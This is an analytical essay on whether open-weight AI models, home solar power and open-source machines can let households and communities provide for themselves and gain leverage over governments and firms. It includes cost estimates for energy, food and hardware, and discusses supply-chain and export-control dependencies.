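# Self-provision and exit with open AI models: protection and political leverage

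## The hope that open AI models will free people from states and firms

Self-provision with open AI models is the idea that a household or community could combine AI it runs itself, cheap solar power and automated machines to make much of what it now buys from companies or receives from a state. Homesteaders, communes and anti-colonial movements held versions of this idea long before computers. AI could make skilled work cheaper, since people who could never hire an engineer or an agronomist can run a program that does a fair part of the same work. Many supporters want only lower bills and more privacy. Others expect a political result, that governments and companies will behave better once people can do without them.

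Pieces of such a household already exist. *Springhouse*, a rural off-grid site, had 700 watts of a planned 2,800 watts of solar panels running in spring 2026, according to its builder. The panels produced roughly 3.7 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of about 150 watts, which is less than a gaming computer draws under load. A desktop computer with an Nvidia graphics processor runs AI models on site, and a smaller computer powered directly by the batteries handles the automation. A greenhouse and a coop are under construction. The builder wants the site to keep working without depending entirely on the cloud, meaning computers that distant companies own and rent out over the internet.

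The company FarmBot sells a gardening robot that travels over a raised bed on tracks, planting and watering. It promises buyers "the freedom of food sovereignty" and says that its smaller model, which covers at most 4.5 square metres, can grow all the vegetables one person needs. The buyer must supply mains electricity, a hose and an internet connection.

Open Source Ecology publishes free plans for 50 machines, including a tractor, an oven and a circuit maker. Its founder, Marcin Jakubowski, took up farming in Missouri after earning a doctorate in physics. When his tractor broke down, he had no choice but to pay the manufacturer, John Deere, for repairs, according to a 2025 article by Tiffany Ng that the trade association FPSA republished. Jakubowski's own tractor costs $12,000 to build, while a commercial one costs around $120,000 on average. Within a few years of the project's launch in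 2008, enthusiasts in several countries had built more than 110 of its machines. Open Source Ecology now invites visitors to build their own homes, grow their own food and power their own lives.

People hope to be free of different things. Jakubowski wanted to be free of John Deere. Micah Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, tells readers that they cannot trust OpenAI and Anthropic with their data and, luckily, do not need these companies. Others hope to be free of the power company, the tax office, or the state itself.

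### The terms

An *open-weight model*, or open model, is an AI model whose parameters (the numbers it acquired in training) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) keeps a couple on a USB stick as a compact but faulty encyclopedia to help restart society after a collapse. He also considers Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, an excellent size for a reasonably well-equipped laptop.

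A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, and usually only the company that built it can run it. In May 2026, *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, by the Stanford researchers Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026), put the leading open model families 6 to 12 months behind the frontier on most personal tasks. Running a model close to the frontier at home costs money, because the desktops and laptops that manufacturers now design for this purpose work best with 128 gigabytes of memory (Ackerman 2026, *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*).

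*Self-provision* means producing goods and services for one's own household or community instead of buying them or receiving them from a state. A family that grows its own beans and runs its own AI model provides for itself to that extent, even if it buys everything else. *Autarky* is self-provision so complete that the family or village needs no outside trade or supply. Jakubowski does not aim at autarky. The machines are supposed to produce food, shelter, cars and fuel, but Jakubowski makes an exception for exotic imports such as coffee, bananas and advanced semiconductors. A village can do without coffee and bananas, but it needs the semiconductors to run its AI.

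The terms *exit* and *voice* come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how customers, members and citizens respond when a firm, an organization or a state lets them down. *Exit* is leaving, or withdrawing one's custom, work, taxes or support. A person can exit without moving, for example by cancelling a chatbot subscription and running an open model at home. *Voice* is trying to change the bad treatment by complaining, voting, organizing or protesting. The same customer could instead have written to the company or campaigned for a privacy law.

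The remaining distinction, between protection and leverage, matters most for what follows. Suppose an electric utility raises its prices by a fifth. A household with its own panels and batteries does not pay the increase, though its neighbours still do. The household has *protection*, meaning that the utility's conduct harms it less, whether or not that conduct changes. But a single household has almost no *leverage*, the ability to make a firm or a ruler change its conduct by withholding something it needs. Customers would have leverage if so many of them left that the increase lost the utility money and the utility cancelled it.

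Writers on open models easily conflate protection with political leverage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that open weights widen the set of people with meaningful influence over how AI develops and who governs it, which sounds like leverage. Evidence from users points to protection, a more modest benefit. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a large online forum for people who run models at home, found that they value working offline, keeping sensitive data on their own machines and avoiding silent updates that change how a model behaves. It describes open models as "tools for autonomy under constraint" more than as vehicles of democratization. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) sees a protective use for whole countries too, which can hold open weights as a hedge against losing access to closed foreign models. But the dependence partly moves elsewhere.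 According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), running models locally reduces reliance on the giant cloud companies but gives new importance to whoever coordinates model releases and hosts the downloads.

### Why rulers needed people

The political hope for open models responds to a fear that AI could make states less dependent on their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have needed citizens to work in the economy and the administration, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Citizens could withhold all of these, or supply them badly, so rulers had reasons to offer something in return. States that needed skilled workers and a motivated army paid for schools and extended political rights. States also rely on most people to pay taxes and keep the peace without being forced, and when force is necessary, police officers and soldiers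 can refuse to use it. On this account, elections are only the most visible of the pressures that keep a government attentive to its citizens.

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that powerful actors care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect whether the powerful keep their power. Technology has shifted the balance between the powerful and ordinary people before. In the essays' example from ancient warfare, bronze was scarce, so a small chariot-riding elite could monopolize it and dominate the battlefield, but iron could arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth spread out when it arrived.

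Automation threatens to reverse that change. If AI does most of the work, most tax revenue will come from AI companies and their customers. If machines watch the streets and fight the wars, a ruler needs fewer soldiers who might disobey. A strike puts no pressure on the ruler if nobody needs the strikers' work. Even without a coup or an AI rebellion, the government may lose its practical reasons to heed elections while still holding them.

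Both works compare this future with the *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes from its people. The comparison is useful but easy to overstate. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI usage, names Oman among the rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Oman is a poor example. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare it with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014 both countries received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in resource income, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept the money.

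Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, since rulers who faced a credible threat of one built welfare states. Norway's case is different because it was already a stable democracy with a competent bureaucracy when it found oil. Resource income removes one of the reasons rulers have to treat people well, but people can still fare well if other reasons remain. Drago and Laine doubt that those other reasons will survive advanced AI, since surveillance could expose a revolt before it starts and cheap autonomous weapons could defeat it.

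They also expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out and still needs people to manage it. One objection to the analogy is that an oil field keeps most of its value even when others drill nearby, while an AI developer must keep spending to stay ahead of competitors, so AI companies may never earn easy rents. This is a fair point about profits, but it is less reassuring for workers, because even fierce competition gives companies that employ hardly anyone no reason to hire.

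The argument remains a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that labor has received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. Drago and Laine also note that corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022. Saudi Arabia draws about 75 percent of its revenue from oil.

If the forecast is right, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax the machines and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on a government stipend lose their economic influence over the government while it gains economic leverage over them. Self-provision then becomes attractive because a household that produces its own food and power has less to lose if the government cuts off the stipend. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine want to spread AI to ordinary people and also strengthen democratic institutions.

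### Who holds the hope

Libertarians have made the most direct case for exit through technology. Adam Thierer argued in 2020, in Cato Unbound's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*, that new technology lets citizens evade bad rules and so pushes officials to fix them. Thierer draws on Hirschman, who held that voice works better when backed by the threat of exit. The main examples are the ride-hailing company Uber and the lodging company Airbnb, which entered markets that regulators had kept closed for decades and so won a hearing that economists' arguments had never won. This is a real case of leverage, but an odd one for advocates of withdrawal, because Uber's passengers had stopped using only taxis. A ban would have annoyed them, and they still lived in the city, paid its taxes and voted in its elections.

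Two replies in Cato Unbound show how much libertarians disagree about digital exit. Ilya Somin observed that it does little for refugees, who often can reach safety only by physically leaving the territory their oppressor controls. Max Borders objected that the goal is to make top-down leadership obsolete rather than to make leaders more accountable.

More radical designs keep exit but abolish voice. Curtis Yarvin's "Patchwork" would replace existing governments with thousands of small sovereign territories, each owned by a joint-stock company that may ignore its residents' opinions. Residents who dislike the arrangement can move. Kevin Carson's *Exit and Voice* attacks such schemes from the libertarian left. Carson accepts exit, and grants that under an oppressive state people often find it easier to get round a policy than to change it. But he argues that some things must run on a single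 policy however decentralized a society becomes, and his examples include workplaces, shared housing and small local power grids. An off-grid village with its own power grid would face this problem, because if the residents have no vote, the owner of the batteries will decide who gets electricity after a week of cloud.

People in a related left-wing tradition want communities to own the machines in common. *Anarchist Automation* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is the tradition's most detailed recent blueprint, covering everything from energy to governance. Garrido-Merchán calls the proposal anarchist because it opposes domination by anyone, including private owners. It would keep the democratic state, work within its institutions, and accept it as a legitimate provider of some goods and enforcer of some rules. An earlier draft considered cryptocurrency schemes, but Garrido-Merchán dropped them because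 they would restore rule by the wealthy in cryptographic form.

The design makes the right to leave an engineering requirement. Every layer of the system needs at least two versions that can run independently, and none may withhold the data, keys or hardware a member needs to switch. That would give members some leverage over a bad cooperative or supplier, but it would not necessarily give them leverage over a bad government. The paper also acknowledges that it has no theory of how anyone would come to adopt the design.

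People with no elaborate political theory have had similar hopes for other technologies. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, in *Solar as Solidarity*, repeats a description of small home solar systems as *swadeshi*, Gandhi's word for the self-sufficiency by which India would make its own goods and reclaim economic power. The computer hobbyists of 1970s California saw mainframes as instruments of large organizations and set out to replace them with small, cheap machines. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, an essay of July 2026, is sympathetic to the hobbyists but notes that their computers were shrinking, while AI gains ability from ever more computing power, data and electricity. The strongest AI systems therefore grow larger and are controlled by fewer people, even as good small ones become able to run on laptops.

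### Three claims in one

The hope, in its full political form, combines three claims: people equipped with open models, energy and machines can produce enough to live on; those in power will leave them alone to do so; and their withdrawal will restrain those in power. Supporters tend to argue for the first claim, citing tractors and solar panels, and to treat the third as a consequence, although the first does not imply it.

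Imagine a valley of two thousand people who grow their food, repair their machines and run open AI models on their own electricity. The national government is funded by taxes on a few large data centers and polices the country mostly with drones. It needs nothing from the valley and leaves it alone. One year the government cancels the elections, and the valley stops paying taxes in protest. The lost revenue is too small for the treasury to notice. The people of the valley still provide for themselves undisturbed, but their protest has not changed what the government does.

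Suppose instead that the government badly needs the valley's grain, taxes and recruits. Then the protest hurts and gives the valley some leverage, but the government also has a strong motive to send in the tax collectors. The claim that people will be left alone therefore conflicts with the claim that they can restrain rulers, since a ruler's indifference makes withdrawal safe but useless as a threat. Both could still hold if a court or mountains protected the valley, or if the government found it cheaper to give way than to send anyone. Indifference doesn't guarantee safety either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an automated economy could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and a government that has no use for the valley's inhabitants may still want its river.

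## What a household or community can make with open models and machines

Whether people can produce enough to live on is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the pump that waters a family's field stops in July. Someone photographs it and asks the open model on the home computer what is wrong. Within a minute, the model answers that a seal is probably worn, explains how to check, and gives the dimensions of a replacement. So far the family has used free model weights, a computer and a little electricity, and has saved a mechanic's fee. It still needs a piece of rubber, a set of spanners, somebody to take the pump apart, and water in the well, none of which the model has made cheaper.

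Anything a household might make for itself needs some of the following: model weights, a computer to run them, electricity, machines or hands to act on the output, materials, and land. A bookkeeping program or an algebra lesson needs only the first three, so a family that has them can make as much software as it likes. Food and heat need all six. Medical care falls in between. A model can help a parent decide at night whether a child's fever is urgent, which is very useful to people who live far from a doctor, but the blood test, the antibiotics and the surgeon must come from elsewhere.

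A short formula gives the size of the difference. Let *s* be the share of a product's cost that pays for knowledge and planning, and let a model make that share *k* times cheaper. The new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

Suppose a model cuts the cost of knowledge to a twentieth (*k* = 20). If knowledge makes up 95 percent of the cost of custom software, the total cost falls to about a tenth. If it makes up 5 percent of the cost of wheat, the total falls by slightly less than 5 percent, and even a perfect, free model could not save more than 5 percent. These shares are only illustrative, and the wheat share is for a farmer who already knows how to grow it. A model that saves a beginner's crop is worth more than the formula suggests.

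### What a home computer can run

The best open models are only about four to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on how the gap is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index, and in May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. That was about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

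The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and computer security in October 2026, and at about seven months for a test of furniture assembly. The furniture test, which is relevant to anyone who wants help with repairs, required models to reason about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months.

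A delay of some months matters little to a household, because tasks like growing beans do not get harder when a better model comes out. The size of the models is a larger obstacle. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would barely fit in the combined memory of eleven home computers with 128 gigabytes each.

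The models that do fit are less capable. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one top gaming card could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular tests. Ellis (2026), in *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks*, reports from daily use at a software company that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is focused but needs careful handling, while bigger open models such as DeepSeek and GLM can explore a problem largely unsupervised, though more slowly. The company bought four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers to run the bigger models, and Ellis calls the purchase of the last two "painful and hard to justify". A family with no technical member has even more reason to want the bigger models, because careful handling takes someone who can already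 tell a good answer from a bad one.

Small models keep improving. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that in about 18 months a single RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026.

Hardware for running models locally has become more expensive. On 28 November 2026, a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory cost at least $3,499.99 with AMD's Strix Halo chip, $5,999.99 with Nvidia's RTX Spark and $7,901 with Nvidia's GB10, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026). A comparable desktop from Framework had cost $1,999 in February 2025. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) attributes the increase to data centers buying up the same memory, and adds that the price of using a model over the internet held steady or fell over the same period. Tom's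 Hardware reported that memory makers raised their contract prices by a record 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Gaming cards have also become more expensive. The cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost over €5,200 in September, about two and a half times the list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). By early November, graphics cards in general cost 35 percent more than three months earlier, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

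A family that buys its own machine therefore pays more than it would have a year ago and gets a weaker model than it could rent. In return, it has privacy and a model that nobody else can switch off.

A computer that costs less than $6,000 can run an open model fast enough for conversation, but it is slow for long jobs. *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (Voltgrid News, 2026) compares computers in that price range running the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fastest for a single user, a $3,999.99 Corsair, produced 19.8 tokens (fragments of words) per second, which is faster than most people read. But a model working through a difficult problem on its own may write 200,000 tokens before it finishes, which would take almost three hours at that speed.

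Electricity is a modest expense on the grid but a serious constraint off it. A small AI computer draws about 150 watts while working, which comes to 1.2 kilowatt-hours over an eight-hour day. Running it day and night would take 3.6 kilowatt-hours, almost everything Springhouse's panels produced. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 graphics card at 575 watts, not counting the rest of the computer.

### Machines that do the work

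If a model can also direct machines, it reduces the labour needed as well as the knowledge, and *s* in the formula becomes much larger. Whether people can make most things at home therefore depends more on robots than on chatbots.

Robots already work unattended where people have arranged the surroundings to suit them. Robot vacuum cleaners cost a few hundred dollars and work well on flat floors. Milking robots run all night without a farmhand, but each one handles around 60 cows and costs well over $100,000, so they suit large dairy farms, not single households. General housework is harder to automate because every kitchen is different. When 1X opened orders for its humanoid household robot, NEO, in October 2025, it charged $20,000 and planned to have employees remotely steer the robot through chores it could not yet do. A family that relies on this help gains little independence from companies,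 because it needs a company's employee to see inside its home and operate the robot.

Open designs help with simpler machines. An AI model could help a builder adapt the plans for Jakubowski's tractor to whatever engine the local scrapyard has. The builder still has to buy steel, hydraulic parts and tyres, and someone has to do the welding.

### The Liberation Stack

Garrido-Merchán's *Anarchist Automation* is the fullest attempt to put these pieces in order. Its central design, the "Liberation Stack", has six layers. Each layer lists the other layers it depends on and has a *gate condition*, an observable sign that a community's version of the layer works.

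| Layer | Depends on | Gate condition |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Nothing | Local clean power and storage, together with any grid connection, keep essential equipment running through the usual outages and soften price shocks |
| Manufacturing | Energy | Workshops have clean power, open designs for essential goods, and more than one possible supplier of materials |
| Food | Energy, partly manufacturing | Local farms meet a substantial part of the demand for staples without relying on one distant supplier or ruining soil and water |
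| Communication | Energy | Messages, voice and video travel over independently run networks, and no single operator can cut the community off |
| Knowledge | Communication | Open libraries cover science and practical subjects, and local models can do routine professional work |
| Governance | Communication, knowledge | Members are connected and informed, and can see and revise the rules for making decisions |

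None of these conditions requires complete self-sufficiency. A grid connection counts toward the energy condition, and a "substantial fraction" of staples satisfies the food condition. The design leaves the size of that fraction open, and a village cannot yet use the gate conditions to check whether it has enough batteries. These numbers depend on climate, local equipment and money, so Garrido-Merchán expects pilot projects to settle them, and retracts an earlier draft's statement that the design had fixed them in advance.

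Open models have done most for the knowledge layer. A $4,000 computer can draft a contract, translate a manual or write the software for a greenhouse, so the condition about routine professional work is at least achievable. But the framework has no layer for land, and its list of dependencies makes self-provision look easier than it is. It lists knowledge as depending on communication but not on manufacturing, although a local model runs on chips that no village workshop can make. It lists energy as depending on nothing, although the panels have to be manufactured. Garrido-Merchán does name reliance on a few makers of panels, inverters and batteries as a threat to the energy layer.

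The design also includes a rule for sharing what the machines produce. Members receive a good according to need if producing one more unit costs so little that charging for it is no longer worthwhile, as long as their combined requests stay within an ecological budget. All other goods keep a price based on cost. Software and advice from a model could fall under this threshold today. Wheat and winter heating do not, and Garrido-Merchán accepts that feeding members who cannot contribute means redistribution, which the other members must pay for. If automation stalls, there may be few material goods to give away.

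Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that much remains unproven. The most ambitious parts assume that machines could in principle do most of the human work that people can specify as a formal task. The mathematical results behind this assumption show that a neural network can *represent* almost any continuous function, but not that it can learn the function from limited data. They also leave open how much human work people can specify this way. Nobody has built the whole stack or tested the conjecture that communities fail more often when they build the upper layers before the lower ones are working.

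Four of the paper's six case studies concern software, knowledge or communication: the Linux operating system, Wikipedia, the federated social networks known as the Fediverse, and guifi.net, a community-owned network with over 40,000 nodes, mostly in rural Catalonia. Even these projects are only partly independent. Paid corporate developers write about 80 percent of recent changes to the core of Linux, and guifi.net complements commercial networks without replacing them. Mondragon, a federation of Basque worker cooperatives, makes physical goods, but it sells them on ordinary markets, and its appliance maker went bankrupt in 2013. The sixth case, Rojava in Syria, is mainly about self-government. The case studies therefore provide the least evidence about food and heat, which households need most.

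### Leaving the grid

Energy is an exception, because researchers have estimated in detail what independence would cost. *Future Residential Energy System Design* (Kleinebrahm, 2024) reprints a 2023 study from *Joule* by Kleinebrahm and colleagues, which covers 41 million freestanding single-family houses in the European Union, Britain and Norway. The researchers used 30 years of weather records to calculate the cheapest off-grid system for 4,000 representative houses, then trained a statistical model to extend the results to the rest. A house counted as technically self-sufficient if sunlight on its own roof could run the appliances, heat the water and keep the rooms between 20 and 26 degrees at every hour of the year.

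With 2020 technology, 53 percent of the houses could supply all their own energy, including heating, and the share could reach 75 percent by 2050. The others fall short because of heating, since 94 percent could already supply the electricity for their own appliances.

Far fewer owners could leave the grid at a price they would accept. For a representative German house, living off the grid cost 5.5 times as much as a grid connection in 2020, and the researchers expect it to cost 1.7 times as much in 2050. If owners are willing to pay up to 50 percent more, about two million houses could leave by 2050, which is 5 percent of the total. This figure depends on the future price of home hydrogen systems, which store summer electricity for the winter. The share falls to 2 percent if these systems cost 20 percent more than the study assumes, and rises above 15 percent if they cost 20 percent less.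 Kleinebrahm told the news agency dpa that leaving the grid will not be the most economical choice even in 2050, Clean Energy Wire reported.

Most of the expense comes from the last steps toward independence from the grid. In 2020, the cheapest arrangement for the German house kept the grid connection but used solar panels, a heat pump and insulation to buy 73 percent less electricity than the same house with plain electric heating. Raising the reduction from 91 to 96 percent cost about €4.50 per kilowatt-hour saved, while grid electricity cost €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. A household can therefore get most of the available protection against price rises while saving money.

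The cost of self-sufficiency depends heavily on location. The study's cheapest self-sufficient house was in Malta, where a family of four needed only 7 kilowatts of panels, a 17-kilowatt-hour battery, a small heat pump, an air conditioner and a hot-water tank, at a total of about €3,100 a year. The study left out wood stoves, so a Finnish family with its own woodland would do much better than the results for Finland suggest. Some off-grid households also reduce their winter demand by using the dishwasher only in summer.

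### A budget for four people

Calories are the simplest part of the budget. Four people who each eat 2,400 kilocalories a day need 4 × 2,400 × 365, or about 3.5 million kilocalories a year. Wheat contains about 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram, so meeting that need with wheat alone would take about 1,030 kilograms. At a yield of 3 tonnes per hectare, growing it takes about a third of a hectare, roughly half a football pitch.

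A prudent family would plant more than a third of a hectare. It needs about 0.6 hectares if it plans for a harvest a third below normal, loses a tenth of the stored grain to damp and mice, and saves 150 kilograms of seed per hectare for sowing. If it grows wheat on each field only every second year to spare the soil, it needs 1.2 hectares, though beans in the off years would also feed people. The family also needs fat and vitamins. FarmBot's smaller robot could help with the vegetables, but covering even a third of a hectare would take more than 750 of them.

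At an assumed $250 a tonne, a year's supply of wheat for a family of four costs about $260, so the $12,000 open-source tractor costs as much as 46 years of wheat. Growing staples at home is a poor way to save money. It makes more sense as insurance against a year when the shops are empty or the family has no income, but two years' worth of grain would give much the same protection for about $500 plus the cost of dry storage.

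Energy and equipment make up most of the remaining cost. In Kleinebrahm's study, the average annual cost at 2020 prices would have been €84 per square metre, including equipment, for houses able to supply all their own energy, compared with €27 for houses on the grid. For a 120-square-metre house, that is about €10,100 a year off the grid and €3,200 on it. At the costs expected for 2050, the off-grid figure falls to about €5,800.

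The table below adds the machines and compares a single family with a community of 125 such families (500 people). It treats a euro as a dollar, which is close enough for a rough estimate, and leaves out land. The single family buys a $4,000 computer and the $12,000 tractor, and spends an assumed $6,000 on a mill, a grain store and implements. The community spends an assumed $250,000 on computers and $600,000 on field equipment, including two commercial tractors at $120,000 each.

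| Yearly cost for four people | Family alone | Family in a community of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid energy at 2020 costs | $10,100 | $10,100 |
| AI computer, replaced every 5 years | $800 | $400 |
| Field equipment, replaced every 15 years | $1,200 | $320 |
| Repairs and fuel, at 5% of the equipment's price | $900 | $240 |
| Total | $13,000 | $11,060 |

AI is a small item in both columns. The lone family's computer pays for itself if it replaces eight hours a year of advice from an agronomist, electrician or accountant who charges $100 an hour, which seems likely. A subscription would give the family a stronger model for $240 a year.

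### What a community of 500 gains

Sharing machines cuts the cost of field equipment by almost three quarters, but the total falls by 15 percent because each house still pays for its own energy system. If everyone stays on the grid, the total drops to about $6,100 for a household on its own and $4,200 for one in the community, so sharing saves nearly a third. A shared energy system might also be cheaper, but Kleinebrahm cites an estimate that in Germany more than 560 households must join before a self-sufficient system becomes economical. A community of 125 households is too small, though the valley of two thousand people imagined earlier would come close.

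The community can also run better models, because its $250,000 buys enough memory for the largest open ones, which no single family could afford to run. Sharing a small machine would be no substitute, because in the Qwen tests the best computer for eight simultaneous requests produced 40 tokens a second in total, or five per user.

Community size helps with farming only up to a point. With the same margins for bad harvests and crop rotation, 500 people need about 155 hectares, which is enough work for two large tractors. But one milking robot would still be too big for them, because the 60 cows it can milk, at 25 litres a day each, would produce three litres of milk per person per day.

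A village's greater gain over a single household is probably having more people. If a parent in a family of four breaks a leg in August, the family may lose its harvest, but a village can send someone else into the field. A village can also spare a few members to become a nurse, a mechanic and an electrician. A model is most useful to these people because they can judge its answers and have the skills and tools to act on them. But like the off-grid village with its own power grid, the village needs a way to make common decisions, such as whose field to harvest first when all the wheat ripens in the same week.

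Neither column of the table includes medicine, clothing, taxes or land, so the family and the village both need something to sell.

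## What self-producers still need from others

Some of what the village of 500 has to buy lasts. Once someone has saved a model's weights to a disk, the village never needs to obtain them again. But batteries wear out, and a model goes out of date even if it still works perfectly. Land and a grid connection depend on somebody's permission, which a household can lose even when all its equipment works.

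| What the household needs | Who can cut it off | How soon the household notices |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, open machine designs | Nobody at a distance, though a fire or a failed disk can destroy them | Never, if a neighbour keeps a copy |
| Chips, batteries, inverters, motors | Manufacturers, and governments that control exports or imports | At the next breakdown, which may be years away |
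| Security fixes | Software developers | Possibly within weeks, if the computer is online |
| New models | AI developers, and governments that control chips or releases | Gradually, over a year or more |
| Land, grid connection, licences | Landlords, utilities, regulators and courts | On the date in the notice |

### Why nobody can take back a downloaded model

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but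 anyone relying on Fable 5 to run a greenhouse, for example, still lost access to the model.

An open model has no such switch, because its weights are an ordinary file and the computer that runs them does not have to contact the developer. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a cheap USB stick, so a government that wanted every copy back would have to search homes. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) states that nobody can recall open weights after their release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House's select committee on China, adds that people can rename a downloaded model, adapt it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

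Owning a copy of an open model does not give a household the means to make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none described its training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A village can adjust such a model to its own needs, but it could not repeat the training even if it had the money.

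### Parts, updates and permission

Equipment wears out at different speeds. Solar panels commonly last 25 years or more, and home batteries perhaps 10 to 15. A family worried about losing its suppliers could buy three $4,000 computers now, for $12,000, and use them one after another for 15 years if each lasts five. This plan works badly for batteries, because they lose capacity even in storage.

Software can let a manufacturer quickly cut off people who would otherwise need it only every few years. Garrido-Merchán lists firmware, the software built into a machine, among the ways a manufacturer can keep control of equipment after selling it. An inverter, which converts a battery's current for household use, may run for ten years without a fault, but if it needs its manufacturer's approval to start, the manufacturer can disable it in an afternoon. Garrido-Merchán also warns about the small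 number of companies that supply seed. A wheat grower can sow part of last year's grain, but seed saved from hybrid maize does not reliably produce plants like the parent crop, so maize growers who use hybrids must buy seed again every spring.

Governments can interrupt supplies too. American farmers had come to rely on cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI, and in December 2025 the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models and components. Farmers who already had drones might not have noticed the restrictions until they needed a part.

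Security fixes are more urgent than new models, because attackers also use open models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Within weeks, an attacker had broken into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions with a freely available Chinese tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A home computer that controls the batteries and greenhouse vents cannot safely stay online for years without security fixes. Disconnecting it removes most of the danger but also cuts off the weather forecast.

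Self-producers still need legal permission, and technology reduces this dependence less than any other. Garrido-Merchán mentions energy rules that shut out community-scale generation, forbid neighbours to trade power, or impose connection terms written for large utilities. Under such rules, a village that owned all its solar panels could still break the law by running a cable across the road to share power. Model licences are a smaller worry for now. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but this requirement doesn't apply to households.

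### Who still publishes open models

Most open models a household would want are Chinese. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI. These laboratories include the makers of Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek.

American and European developers also publish weights. The American start-up Reflection AI released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Beam has 501 billion parameters, so even compressed it needs about 250 gigabytes of memory, an amount a village could afford more easily than a family. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights over the summer, and that a Swiss public consortium has released a national model with its data and training code. IBM and the French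 company Mistral were still publishing models under a permissive licence around the start of December (AIAIAI.FYI, *Open source*), but these were small, specialised models for tasks such as reading documents and searching images.

Developers give weights away for reasons that may not last. Nvidia gains when more people run models on its chips. In July 2026 it joined Microsoft, Meta and 22 others in signing a public letter defending open weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that China subsidizes open models to make other countries depend on them, and that it has already begun to tighten the terms. The committee wants an American alternative and so has every reason to stress the danger, but there is some evidence for its claim. The Straits Times'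 *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have discussed such curbs with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, a family would keep its copy of Qwen 3.8 but might never get a successor.

### The American rule on rented chips

The US government can also slow the supply of open models without restricting the models themselves. It limits exports of the most advanced US chips to China, so Chinese developers have rented computing power from data centers in other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing.

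The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in a guide for its clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The agency is accepting comments until 19 January, so the threshold could still change.

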